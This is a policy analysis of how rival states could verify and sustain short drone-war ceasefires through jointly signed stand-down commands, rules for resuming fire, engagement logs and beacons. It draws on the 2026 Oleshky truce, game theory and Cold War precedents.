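Whether the other side has stopped and when to resume can be very different questions, as a recent truce showed. From October 27 to November 1, 2026, Russia and Ukraine stopped fighting around Oleshky, a Russian-occupied town across the river from Kherson, so that aid could get in and civilians could leave. ABC News' *Ceasefire in Russian-occupied Ukrainian city holds for first 30 hours, officials say* (2026) reported that the human rights ombudspersons of both countries had seen no violations in that time. The Straits Times' *Longest truce of Ukraine war ends in Kherson* (2026) reported that neither side had announced any violations by the time the truce ended.

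Ukraine's army disagreed. Hodunova (2026), in *What Russia's military buildup during Oleshky ceasefire could mean for Kherson Oblast*, quotes officers who recorded Russian units rotating, strengthening their positions and bringing in ammunition, although the agreement banned large movements of troops and equipment. The regional governor said Russia had restored what Ukraine had spent about a year destroying. Altman (2026), in *Ukraine Regretting White House-Brokered Temporary Ceasefire In Strategic Riverside Town Of Oleshky*, could not verify this, and Russia had not commented. Ukraine's ombudsman had helped negotiate the truce and its army had to keep fighting afterwards, so each had a reason to judge the truce differently. They could still dispute whether Russia had complied even if they agreed that the shooting had stopped.

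The sample message doesn't mention movement. Two hours is too short to bring up a new brigade, but a drone that lands at 02:30 could easily have a fresh battery by 03:00. State A would need to fly over State B's positions to see such preparations, but in Kherson a Ukrainian brigade counted Russian reconnaissance flights as violations too. The codebook should therefore allow each side a few unarmed flights on agreed routes.

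Many safe states, such as a disarmed warhead, can't be seen from outside, but wreckage can provide evidence. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests examining downed drones for flight logs, images and video to establish whether they attacked without human control. The same data might show when a drone took off and whether it received the halt signal. However, he notes that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. State A is also unlikely to finish such an examination within two hours.

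State B's army may not have followed an order to stop, so it matters whether its government gave one. Ukrainian sources quoted in Meduza's *If this works, it will be the first real ceasefire* (2026) said the Oleshky truce was partly a test of whether troops would obey such an order. One said that Ukrainian troops had repeatedly demanded guarantees that nothing bad would happen if they stopped. Another thought that Russia's rigid chain of command made a truce easier for Russia to organise than for Ukraine's decentralised army. An attack during a halt could therefore come from a government that is cheating, a crew that refused to stop or a drone that never received the message.

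### How likely one reported attack is to be deliberate

Suppose State A's sensors report an attack by State B during the halt. The probability that it was deliberate depends on how often each kind of report occurs. The following rates are illustrative:

- **Deliberate attacks.** State B's forces make one deliberate attack in 40 percent of halts, at a random moment, and none in the rest. That is an average of 0.4 per halt.
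- **Stragglers.** Twenty drones miss the order, and each attacks once. This lies between the single straggler expected when losses are independent and the hundred in a jammed valley. Half of the remaining stragglers attack in each five-minute period, so five are left after ten minutes.
- **False alarms.** The sensors report one attack per halt that never happened, also at a random moment.

Without a grace period, State A can expect 21.4 reports per halt, of which 0.4 are deliberate attacks. The chance that any one report is deliberate is 0.4 divided by 21.4, or about 2 percent. A grace period removes most of the stragglers from the count:

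| Grace period | Straggler attacks afterwards | Deliberate attacks afterwards | False alarms afterwards | Chance that a report is deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 10 minutes | 5 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 6% |
| 20 minutes | 1.25 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 14% |
| 30 minutes | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 22% |
| 60 minutes | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 28% |

Waiting longer makes each later report more informative, but the gain stops at about 29 percent because false alarms continue after the last straggler has landed. Beyond half an hour, State A would learn more from better sensors than from a longer grace period.

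A long grace period also gives State B more time to attack without consequences. If State B always timed its deliberate attack for the first ten minutes, the attack would be hidden among about 15 attacks by stragglers, and fewer than 3 percent of the reports in that period would be deliberate. Ten minutes seems a fair compromise for small drones, but weapons with longer flight times need a separate allowance.

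In real truces, fighting does not always stop on time. The Cyprus News Agency reported that on June 19, 2026, sirens warned of a suspected drone at Zarit, in northern Israel, shortly after a truce between Israel and Hezbollah began. American sources told Axios that fighting had continued past the agreed hour.

State A can improve on the table's estimates by ruling out some of the explanations. If radar shows that the attacking drone took off at 02:40, it wasn't a straggler that was already flying when the halt began. With a ten-minute grace period, that raises the chance of a deliberate attack from 6 to 29 percent. If State A also finds the wreckage, it can rule out a false alarm. The attack was then almost certainly deliberate, unless the launching base never received the order to halt, but a local commander, rather than the government, may have ordered it.

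State A also has to weigh the harm from each possible mistake. If ending a genuine halt would do it four times as much harm as ignoring one deliberate attack, it should end the halt only when it is more than 80 percent sure the attack was deliberate. No single report in the table would make it nearly that sure.

### Why strict retaliation unravels a truce

Many governments would find it natural to answer every attack with an attack. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the same two players meet repeatedly, this strategy is called tit-for-tat. A player cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move. It works well until somebody makes a mistake. If a false alarm leads State A to strike once, State B strikes back, and the two keep retaliating although neither meant to break the truce. A stricter strategy, Grim, never cooperates again after one defection. *Forgiver triumphs in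 alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) points out that noise inevitably pushes Grim into permanent defection.

The effect on a two-hour halt is drastic. Divide it into 24 periods of five minutes, and suppose that in each period each side has a 5 percent chance of wrongly recording a deliberate attack. If one such report from either side ends the halt, it survives the full two hours only 8.5 percent of the time:

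0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 0.085

If a side ends the halt only after reports in two periods in a row, the halt survives about 90 percent of the time. This assumes that errors are independent. Errors caused by stragglers in the same jammed valley would not be, so the real improvement would be smaller.

People seem to adjust to noise in this way without being told to. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. In the main versions, each choice had a one-in-eight chance of turning into its opposite, and players saw their partner's actual move but not the intended one. Where cooperation could pay, they still cooperated in 63 to 77 percent of the rounds immediately after a partner's first defection, compared with 13 to 42 percent in games without errors. The most common cooperative strategies waited for two or three defections before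 punishing.

Forgiveness works only under some conditions. In the version of the experiment with the smallest rewards for cooperation, always defecting was the most common strategy and earned the most. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) finds that forgiving strategies do better than unforgiving ones when players are patient and errors are rare. Two governments that expect many more halts may be patient, but a government that could win the war immediately by destroying an idle fleet has no reason to be. Errors are also common in the first ten minutes of a halt.

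An opponent can also exploit a forgiving strategy. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) discusses tit-for-two-tats, which punishes only two defections in a row, so an opponent can defect every second round without being punished. One remedy is generous tit-for-tat, which forgives at random so that the opponent can't count on it. A minister would struggle to explain why the response to an attack was left to chance, and retaliating once the total number of attacks reaches a set limit would give much the same protection.

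Another approach is contrition, in which a player who defected by accident accepts the punishment without retaliating. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* finds that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to noise, while contrition restores cooperation even faster among those who have. State B can be contrite about a straggler because it can find out that one of its drones missed the order. State A has to tell State B about every report, however, because State B has no other way to learn of a false alarm that appears only on State A's screens.

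### A rule for resuming fire

These results suggest a rule that the two states could put in their codebook. The numbers are illustrative.

1. During the grace period, each side shoots down the weapons that attack it and records everything else.
2. After the grace period, a side that detects an attack immediately sends the other the place and time. The other side has five minutes to identify the weapon and help stop it, or to give evidence that no attack took place.
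3. One unexplained attack does not end the halt. After two within 15 minutes, or four in total, the victim may give the 30 minutes' notice that the sample message requires.
4. If the attacks stop and the other side accounts for them before the notice runs out, the victim withdraws it.
5. If 20 or more weapons attack at once, the victim may end the halt without notice.

The limit of four prevents State B from making one free attack every 16 minutes. Withdrawing the notice allows the halt to resume quickly after a mistake. The exception for a mass attack is necessary because forgiveness only makes sense if there will be another round, and State A's fleet might not survive a 30-minute wait. The sample message has no such exception and would need one.

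State B could still lie in its replies and blame each deliberate attack on a straggler. It could not do so for long, because stragglers run out of battery and State A can check these claims against the take-off times its radar recorded.

### Logs, beacons and shared sensors

Engagement logs could expose some of those lies later. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a log to show that a human ordered each attack. The state keeps the full record, including the video the operator saw and the commands given. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to inspection, calculates a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit, and stores it with the time of the attack. A treaty organisation collects the hashes but can't learn anything about the attack from them. In a dispute, the state hands over the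 record, and the organisation checks that it still produces the same hash.

A stand-down log could record when each drone received the halt and what it did next. If State B sent a combined hash of its drones' logs to State A or a mediator every few minutes, State B couldn't rewrite those logs undetected after an incident at 02:40. But a hash, like the signatures on treaty sensors, doesn't prove that the original data were true.

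Logs are also slow to arrive. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) expects a state to wait perhaps months before handing over its records, so that they no longer help its enemy in the fighting. Records released that late might still deter a government from cheating, but State A couldn't use them to decide whether to resume fire at 03:00. Altmann proposes that a weapon that destroys itself when it attacks should first send its record to the control station. A straggler often can't do this, since the jamming that blocked the halt signal may also block its report. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study possible ways of cheating. He also suggests that states could start without a treaty by having a trusted intermediary hold the hashes.

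Beacons work faster. Each drone that accepts the halt could broadcast a short signed message with its position, and State A could watch hundreds of them turn away from the border. But the same broadcasts would give State A a map of State B's surviving fleet and, as the drones landed, of its bases, which State A could use as soon as the halt ended. Low-power beacons that only nearby receivers can pick up would reduce this danger, as would switching each one off once its drone is ten kilometres behind the border.

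Beacons can also mislead. State B could put them on cheap decoys and send the real drones forward without a beacon signal. A missing signal proves little, because the drone may have crashed or run out of power. Beacons would be most useful for preventing accidents, since State A's gunners could see which approaching drones had stood down.

Shared sensors give both governments the same evidence. If a border camera sends its pictures to both capitals, State B learns of a false alarm as soon as State A does and can explain it. During the Oleshky truce, the Ukrainian delegation tried drone surveillance and direct contact between the two armies. Altman reports that one of its negotiators said this had helped show how the sides could verify local truces without relying only on competing intelligence claims. The dispute over Russian movements afterwards suggests that the experiment didn't settle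 much. Both sides would also have to protect the sensors from their own troops, who may not want the enemy to watch them.

### Whether software should judge violations

The main argument for letting software decide is speed, since an officer studying the evidence may lose the fleet before reaching a conclusion. Software can also apply the agreed rule consistently at any hour, regardless of pressure from the press. *Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) describes a program for the noisy prisoner's dilemma that learns how the other player normally behaves and tries to use this to distinguish accidents from deliberate defections. However, that program has many rounds to learn from, whereas State A might be in its first halt. State B could also study the program and disguise its attacks as accidents.

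The argument against automating the decision to resume fighting is that officers can choose to overlook a violation, which a program that counts attacks could not do. In August 2026 a Hezbollah drone attacked Israeli troops in southern Lebanon during a truce, causing no casualties or damage. *Hezbollah violated ceasefire with FPV drone strike on IDF force, military confirms* (Yehoshua, 2026) reports that the Israeli army at first concealed the attack on the orders of the general in charge of the northern front, and later confirmed it as a violation. The general's reasons may have had nothing to do with keeping the peace. A little over a week earlier, the army had called another single drone a "blatant violation of the ceasefire", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Army Accuses Hezbollah of Truce Violation, Launching Drone in South Lebanon* (2026). Human discretion can inflame a truce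 as well as protect it, and an officer who hides violations may also be hiding them from the government.

It is probably better to let software do whatever keeps the halt going and let people decide when to end it. Software can count reports, send queries and shoot down a weapon that is attacking. If it wrongly keeps a halt in force, the halt still expires at 04:20, but wrongly ending one restarts the kind of runaway exchange that the stand-down was meant to stop. The drawback is that in a mass attack, State A's interceptors would have to hold out until an officer gave the order to strike back.

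### One stand-down, minute by minute

The following timeline applies the sample message and the rule for resuming fire to the border case. All times are in UTC.

| Time | What happens | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | State B shoots down the stray patrol drone, and both fleets start to fight | Officers may not realise for several minutes that a battle has begun |
| 02:10 | The leaders agree by telephone to stop, and their staffs exchange the text | One side may stall until its next wave has struck |
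| 02:15 | Both general staffs sign, and every transmitter starts repeating the message | A missing officer or an expired certificate may block the signature |
| 02:20 | The halt begins, and drones hold fire and turn away from the border | A drone with a false position may place itself outside the strip and keep attacking |
| 02:24 | One of State B's stragglers hits a fuel truck, and State A records it | State A's crews may strike the launcher in anger |
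| 02:30 | The grace period ends, with perhaps five straggler attacks still to come | State A may treat the next one as proof of cheating |
| 02:34 | State A reports an explosion near marker 20, and State B shows that one of its own drones destroyed itself after landing | Jamming on the line between the two staffs may turn a false alarm into an unexplained attack |
| 02:52 | A drone hits a State A radar post, and State B has no explanation | State B may be lying, or may not know what its own brigade is doing |
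| 03:05 | A second unexplained attack follows, and State A gives notice that the halt will end at 03:35 | State B may use the 30 minutes to strike first |
| 03:15 | State B finds that one brigade never passed the order to the pilots of its cable-guided drones, and stops them by telephone | The brigade commander may refuse |
| 03:25 | State A has seen no further attacks and withdraws its notice | Some units may receive the notice but not the withdrawal |
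| 03:50 | The last moment at which 30 minutes' notice could end the halt early passes | A side planning an attack may simply wait for 04:20 |
| 04:00 | Both sides sign message 2, which extends the halt to 06:20 | Either side may refuse, as Russia did when Ukraine offered to extend the Oleshky truce |
| 04:20 | The original halt expires, and the extension keeps the drones that received it from attacking | A drone that missed message 2 won't attack by itself, but it will accept an order to attack from a commander who also missed it |

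## Whether states would build a halt command their enemy can trigger

State A and State B can stop their drones at 02:20 only if they fitted them with stand-down receivers years earlier, before either knew who would be winning. No government has publicly agreed to anything like this. In the closest case on record, which concerned nuclear missiles, the US Air Force refused.

### The Air Force and the destruct switch

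The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear missiles and bombers, would not put the destruct devices from test flights on missiles that were ready for war. According to Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*, which Allen and Levin cite for this history, SAC worried that the Soviets would find a way to blow up all the missiles in flight. General Thomas Power, an early head of SAC, also worried that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let agents on the inside who understood it turn the weapons into duds.

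SAC was consistent in accepting a destruct command on test flights and refusing one on nuclear missiles. On a test flight, a false command wastes one missile, while having no command could let a rocket fall on a town. In a nuclear war, an enemy who stole the method might destroy the whole force. The command would help only after an accidental or unauthorised launch of a nuclear missile, and nobody has ever reported one, so an officer whose job was to guarantee retaliation had good reason to refuse it.

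It is unclear whether anyone calculated the risks. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and several defence contractors and questioned senior former officials, but found no official study of controlling nuclear missiles after launch. A secret study may exist, but the refusal looks more like a judgement than an analysis. Frankel also quotes McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to two presidents: "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel designed his disable code to offer that assurance in wartime, but no stand-down between enemies could offer it, because the same code would let either side cheat.

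In *Strategic Weapons*, Cole (2001) reports that former Senator Sam Nunn proposed that the United States, Russia and other countries install self-destruct devices on their nuclear missiles, with each government controlling its own. Nunn thought this would protect everyone from a stray launch more cheaply and effectively than a missile defence system. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) later wrote that missiles still could not be called back and had no self-destruct mechanism. States would have to accept much more with a direct halt than under Nunn's proposal, because their enemy could trigger it.

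States could accept a halt command somewhat more easily for drones than for nuclear missiles. A nuclear force deters an attack only if the enemy believes it will work, so even a rumour of a stolen halt code weakens deterrence. A drone fleet that wrongly stops for two hours may lose a battle, but its owner still has artillery and aircraft, and can field new drones within a month.

### What a weapon gives away by answering

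Armies have another reason to distrust equipment that reacts to outside signals, which is that an enemy can use its replies to identify it. During the Vietnam War, North Vietnam's MiG-21 fighters carried transponders that answered radio queries so that ground controllers could identify and guide them. In early 1972, the US Air Force moved ten F-4 fighters with a secret device called Combat Tree to a base in Thailand. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bob Lodge and the Making of Air Force Vietnam Aces*, a memoir by an officer who flew with the device, describes how Combat Tree used the MiGs' transponders to identify them long before anyone could see them.

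Ordinary radar showed an aircraft but not whose it was. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, crews had given up firing missiles beyond visual range because the shots were often more dangerous to other Americans than to the enemy. Combat Tree let crews identify MiGs by their transponders. On August 28, 1972, an F-4 crew picked up a MiG's transponder at about 70 miles, then manoeuvred behind the MiG and shot it down. On a mission in May, the F-4s' radar had not picked up approaching MiG-21s until they were about 17 miles away. A MiG pilot could have switched off his transponder, but that would have made it harder for his own controllers to guide him.

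A stand-down receiver can verify a halt command without transmitting, so the risk shown by Combat Tree applies mainly to optional features that do transmit. Beacons that show a drone has stopped would help an enemy locate it, as the MiGs' transponders did. Drones that relay the halt to each other by radio would create the same risk, although they would transmit only briefly and at low power.

Obeying a halt command would also give the enemy information. If State B could halt State A's drones directly, it could order a ten-second stop and watch on radar which aircraft turned away. It would learn which drones had working receivers, and could guess that the remaining aircraft had human pilots or had lost the signal. State B could not run this test with a joint halt unless State A also signed the command. With a relayed request, it would learn only how State A's officers respond.

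### Kill switches in imported equipment

In March 2025, Washington paused arms deliveries and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, and some Europeans began to ask whether it could also switch off the F-35 fighters it had sold them. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme denied that the aircraft has a kill switch, a hidden way to disable it remotely. But buyers still depend on American software updates and spare parts, and an air force that stops receiving them will eventually be unable to fly the jets.

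Later that year, Oslo's public transport company, Ruter, tested a Chinese-built electric bus. It found that the manufacturer could access the bus's control systems remotely to update the software, so in theory it could also stop the bus. Nobody reported that the manufacturer had ever done so.

The buyers in both cases were alarmed that an ally or supplier might have a switch. A direct halt would knowingly give one to an enemy, which a defence minister would probably struggle to justify to a parliament. A joint halt is easier to justify because it is public and does nothing without the government's own signature.

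Many armies import their drones, and a buyer would want to know whether the seller had kept a way into the receiver that accepts the halt command. To guard against this, the buyer would need to generate its own signing keys, load them without the seller's help and inspect the receiver's software. Sellers rarely allow this much access, so countries that build their own drones would find a stand-down command easier to accept.

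### Why the side that is ahead would refuse

A halt does more harm to an army that is winning, or that expects to win by moving faster. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, describes how strong the incentive to move fast has become at sea. In the missile age, the fleet that attacks effectively first has tended to win. Chinese doctrine relies on sudden attacks that catch aircraft on the ground and ships in port. A ten-minute pause would give the defender time to move both, and the attacker would lose the advantage of its speed.

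This objection is decisive against a direct halt, and against a treaty that stops everyone's weapons automatically when fighting escalates. It is much weaker against a joint halt, because a state that builds the receiver gains the option to halt but can still decline to sign if it is winning.

Generals may still prefer not to have the option, because once the receivers exist, allies, mediators and voters can ask why the government won't use them. A president told that the fighting could stop in five minutes may also overrule a general who wants another day. For the president, this is probably the best reason to build the system.

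### The locks that Washington let Moscow hear about

In the 1960s, the United States began putting electronic locks on its nuclear weapons overseas. The locks, called permissive action links, kept a weapon from working without a code that only a few people held. American officials spoke about them openly early in the decade, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would install its own. The United States was safer if a Soviet officer could not fire a nuclear weapon without Moscow's permission.

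This is good evidence that a government will help an enemy control the enemy's own weapons when an accident would hurt both of them. It is weak evidence that Washington or Moscow would have let the other send a stop command to its weapons. Knowing about the locks gave Moscow no power over American weapons, and Washington would have gained no power over Soviet weapons if Moscow had fitted them with locks. The precedent does support publishing the design of a stand-down receiver or sharing methods for testing one.

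The locks also spread slowly. In 1990, about thirty years after the first locks, Frankel noted that thousands of nuclear weapons on American naval vessels still had none and that the Navy relied on human procedures instead. If a navy can resist a lock whose code its own government holds, it will probably be even more resistant to a receiver that checks for an enemy's signature.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) make the argument from self-interest in a different setting when they ask how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that it will gain overwhelming power through AI. They answer the objection that reassuring an enemy is a concession by arguing that the purpose of reassurance is to spare the United States a war. They point out that at times during the Cold War, Washington designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the ability to win. A stand-down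 has the same justification, since State A would accept limits on its drones in its own interest and not as a favour to State B.

### Rules that rivals have agreed on

Rivals have often agreed on rules for weapons that they could not control from moment to moment. The prize law that European states developed from the twelfth century governed whom warships and privateers on long voyages could attack and how they had to treat captured crews. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limited dangerous manoeuvres between their navies. The agreement made collisions rarer and less severe, though Soviet ships still deliberately bumped American ones in the 1980s.

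In *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would set rules for how autonomous weapons behave near each other, require states to share information about deployments in disputed areas, and perhaps add a hotline for incidents. They also identify the problem that a stand-down is meant to solve. If leaders agree to a ceasefire but can't recall weapons that have lost their communications link, the fighting may continue and could wreck the truce talks. Human forces have fought on in the same way, as at the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, when news of the peace treaty signed in Europe had not yet crossed the Atlantic.

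The agreement would contain no halt command. It relies on rules that each weapon carries with it, and three of the suggested measures would have affected the border case:

- **Shooting second.** Each state could declare that its autonomous weapons fire only if someone fires at them. State B's drones would then have left the stray patrol drone alone. But after one mistaken shot, the same rule would permit every shot that followed.
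- **Marking.** Autonomous systems could show how autonomous they are with lights, paint or a radio broadcast. State A's officers might then have known sooner that no person had ordered the first shot, although a broadcast would also help an enemy find the drone.
- **Areas without autonomous weapons.** A strip along the border would have kept the fleets apart. Governments may refuse, however, because withdrawing from disputed land can look like giving up a claim to it.

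Horowitz and Scharre think the best rules are self-enforcing, because breaking them hurts the side that does so. Their example is the ban on killing soldiers who surrender. An army that ignores it will face enemies who fight to the death. A stand-down is partly self-enforcing too, since nobody will sign another with a government that abuses the first. But this deters abuse only if the government expects to need another halt, so it won't deter one that can destroy its enemy's fleet during the first.

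The 2021 CNAS paper gives a discouraging example from the First World War. Prize law required submarines to surface before attacking merchant ships, which exposed them to gunfire. The rules collapsed because the advantage of attacking without warning was too great. A government that refuses a stand-down could fairly argue that drones holding fire in front of an enemy are as exposed as a surfaced submarine.

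Rules can limit a fight even when they fail to prevent it. India and China had agreed not to use firearms along their disputed border. When their troops clashed in 2020, they fought mostly with fists and clubs. Soldiers died, but probably fewer than if both sides had been shooting.

### What happened when researchers tested such rules

The 2024 CNAS study looked for measures that the United States and China could adopt within 5 to 15 years. It recommends a declaration that Washington could make alone, then small additions to existing agreements, and finally a fuller deal. That deal would include shared radio frequencies for communicating with uncrewed ships and aircraft, a promise not to blind their sensors or disrupt their control links, and a ban on arming them with nuclear weapons.

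*Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) describes a provision that comes close to a stand-down. A state would tell the other side that one of its uncrewed platforms has "gone rogue" and is no longer under control, so that the other side doesn't treat an attack as deliberate. This gives the enemy information but no power over the weapon, which makes it much easier for an army to accept than a halt command. State A and State B could use the same kind of notice for stragglers.

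The study also favours rules that each side can check. A state can see where a drone is, how it moves, how it is marked and what it broadcasts, but not whether a person or a computer is flying it or under what conditions it will shoot. It could easily see a drone turn away from the border, but not a stand-down receiver inside the drone. Even so, verification might be difficult to discuss with China, which tends to see it as an advantage for the stronger party and wants trust to come first.

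The researchers then tried their measures in a tabletop exercise, in which participants played out a hypothetical crisis. The results suggested that the measures might not work once a crisis was fully under way. Shugart explains that a government might drop them because losing a drone angers the public less than losing a crew, so both sides might use drones to put pressure on each other without starting a war. The study calls this a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. It also predicts that, in large-scale combat, states would quickly abandon any limits they had placed on their autonomous weapons.

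One exercise about one imagined crisis can't establish how real governments would behave. It also tested rules for avoiding incidents, which a state has reason to break while it still wants to apply pressure, whereas a joint halt comes later, once both governments have decided that the pressure has gone too far. The exercise gives more reason to worry that a state might suspend a stand-down agreement early in a crisis and switch off its receivers just before it needed them. Under the study's proposals, either side could suspend most of the measures at any time.

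### When a halt is worth building

A government deciding whether to install stand-down receivers has to compare two dangers over the years that its drones will be in service. The receivers are worth having if

*s* × *p* × *L* > *q* × *D*

On the left, *p* is the chance of a runaway fight that both governments want to stop, *L* is the loss if nothing stops it, and *s* is the share of that loss that the halt would prevent. On the right, *q* is the chance that a forged or dishonest halt stops the government's own weapons, and *D* is the resulting damage. The formula leaves out the price of the receivers, which is small compared with the losses in a battle.

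Suppose State A estimates a 5 percent chance of a runaway fight over ten years and a loss of 100 if one occurs. These numbers, like the others, are illustrative.

| Design | Share of loss prevented (*s*) | Chance of a harmful stop (*q*) | Damage (*D*) | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Worth building if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct halt | 80% | 20% | 40 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 10% |
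| Joint halt | 60% | 5% | 40 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.3% |
| Relayed request | 30% | 3% | 20 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2% |

A direct halt, which lets State B send a stop command straight to State A's drones, prevents the most loss because it is fast and reaches drones that have lost contact with their own command. But State B could use it as a weapon in any conflict, so the chance of a stop that harms State A is high, and State A should refuse it.

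A joint halt takes longer to arrange. Its 5 percent risk comes mostly from State B signing a halt it doesn't intend to keep, since a forger would need both governments' keys. The benefit outweighs these drawbacks, so State A should build it.

The relayed request can't stop drones that State A can't reach. But it does less damage if State B is lying, because those drones never stopped and State A can order the others back into action as soon as it notices the lie. Its net benefit is 0.9, compared with 1.0 for the joint halt, but the difference is meaningless because the numbers behind it are guesses.

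The two states may reach different conclusions. If State A has the stronger fleet, it has more to lose from a false halt. Doubling the damage in each row raises the expected damage from a joint halt to 4.0, above its benefit of 3.0. The relayed request's benefit of 1.5 still exceeds its expected damage of 1.2. Because a joint halt needs receivers on both sides, State A's refusal would leave the two governments with only relayed requests.

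State A could reduce the damage by keeping some drones without receivers, so that no false halt could stop its whole fleet. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the more confident a state is that it could strike back with nuclear weapons after an attack, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. A reserve of drones might give State A similar confidence, but those drones would be harder to stop in a genuine halt. If the reserve cut the damage from 80 to 50 and the share of loss prevented from 60 to 50 percent, the harm and benefit of a joint halt would both be 2.5. State A would have no reason to prefer either choice, and State B would have to accept that part of the enemy fleet couldn't receive the signal.

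A president who insists on zero risk will reject every row of the table, because every row has some chance of a harmful stop. But refusing the receiver leaves the risk of a runaway fight unchanged. The people who decide may still prefer to refuse it, because if a forged halt loses a battle, an inquiry will find out who approved the receiver, but if a battle runs out of control for lack of one, probably nobody will be blamed.

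### What the two sides disagree about

Supporters of a recall system for missiles mainly make engineering arguments. Allen and Levin may be right that the United States could now protect a recall link, and for missiles, keeping thieves and forgers out would remove most of the danger.

The same argument is much weaker for a halt between enemies. Suppose that perfect cryptography reduced the risk in a joint halt from 5 to 4 percent. The expected loss would fall only from 2.0 to 1.6, because the remaining risk is that a government sends a validly signed halt command while intending to cheat, and better keys cannot prevent that.

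The two sides also disagree about how often wars start or grow by accident. The 2024 CNAS study concedes that few major wars have begun this way, but it cites the second Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964, when bad weather and false radar readings convinced American forces that North Vietnamese boats were attacking. The attack seems never to have happened, yet the United States used it to justify entering the war directly. The study expects the risk between the United States and China to grow, because both would gain by striking first and AI may leave them less time to think. Skeptics can cite the rarity of accidental wars in the past, though anyone worried about the risk can reply that none of those cases involved large autonomous fleets.

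Whether State A should accept a joint halt depends mainly on how likely a runaway fight is relative to a dishonest halt. With the numbers in the table, it should accept if it expects at least two genuine halts for every three dishonest ones, or at least four for every three if its fleet is the stronger. Two people who agree completely about the cryptography could still reach opposite conclusions, because an officer who thinks wars are nearly always deliberate will expect most halt requests to be tricks, while a diplomat who thinks governments often stumble into fights they regret will expect most to be sincere.

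Trust would also have to last as long as the weapons do. A promise that was sincere when a government made it may no longer hold after an election or after the government changes its mind, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift problem". State A might install its receivers under a president who wants them, and a later president might secretly disable them before the next battle.

### What governments said in 2026

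Recent statements suggest that the major powers are moving away from even mild commitments. At the third summit on the responsible military use of AI, held in Spain, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the joint declaration, according to Volpi Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. The United States, China, Russia and Israel all refused. The United States had signed the previous summit's declaration in 2024, and China had signed the one before that in 2023. Missiles stay in storage for much longer than it took either country to change its position.

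In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, ordered the Pentagon to find and remove bureaucratic barriers to its use of AI. China has at times supported some kind of ban on autonomous weapons while its army automates as much as it can. At the UN in 2023, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations gave priority to human control and added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." AFP reported that the parties to the UN weapons convention nevertheless agreed in November 2026 to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an instrument.

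None of these governments was answering a question about stand-down signals. Patell and Guest come closest to the subject when they consider building limits into American weapons that would physically prevent a first strike, or placing valuable assets where other countries could seize them if the United States broke its promise. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today. A receiver that obeys only a jointly signed order would limit sovereignty less, but it would face the same objection.

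A refusal to sign a general declaration is weaker evidence than it looks, because a state that signs one limits itself without getting anything definite from its main rival in return. The Incidents at Sea Agreement, by contrast, was a narrow exchange that two enemies signed in the middle of the Cold War. Horowitz still recommends a similar agreement for AI-enabled weapons, and notes that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

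Stand-downs would probably begin between two neighbours that fear an accident and whose officers already telephone each other, as India's and Pakistan's do. They could start with relayed requests to halt. Russia and Ukraine are much less likely to go first, because their war was not an accident and each would expect the other to use a halt to prepare its next attack.
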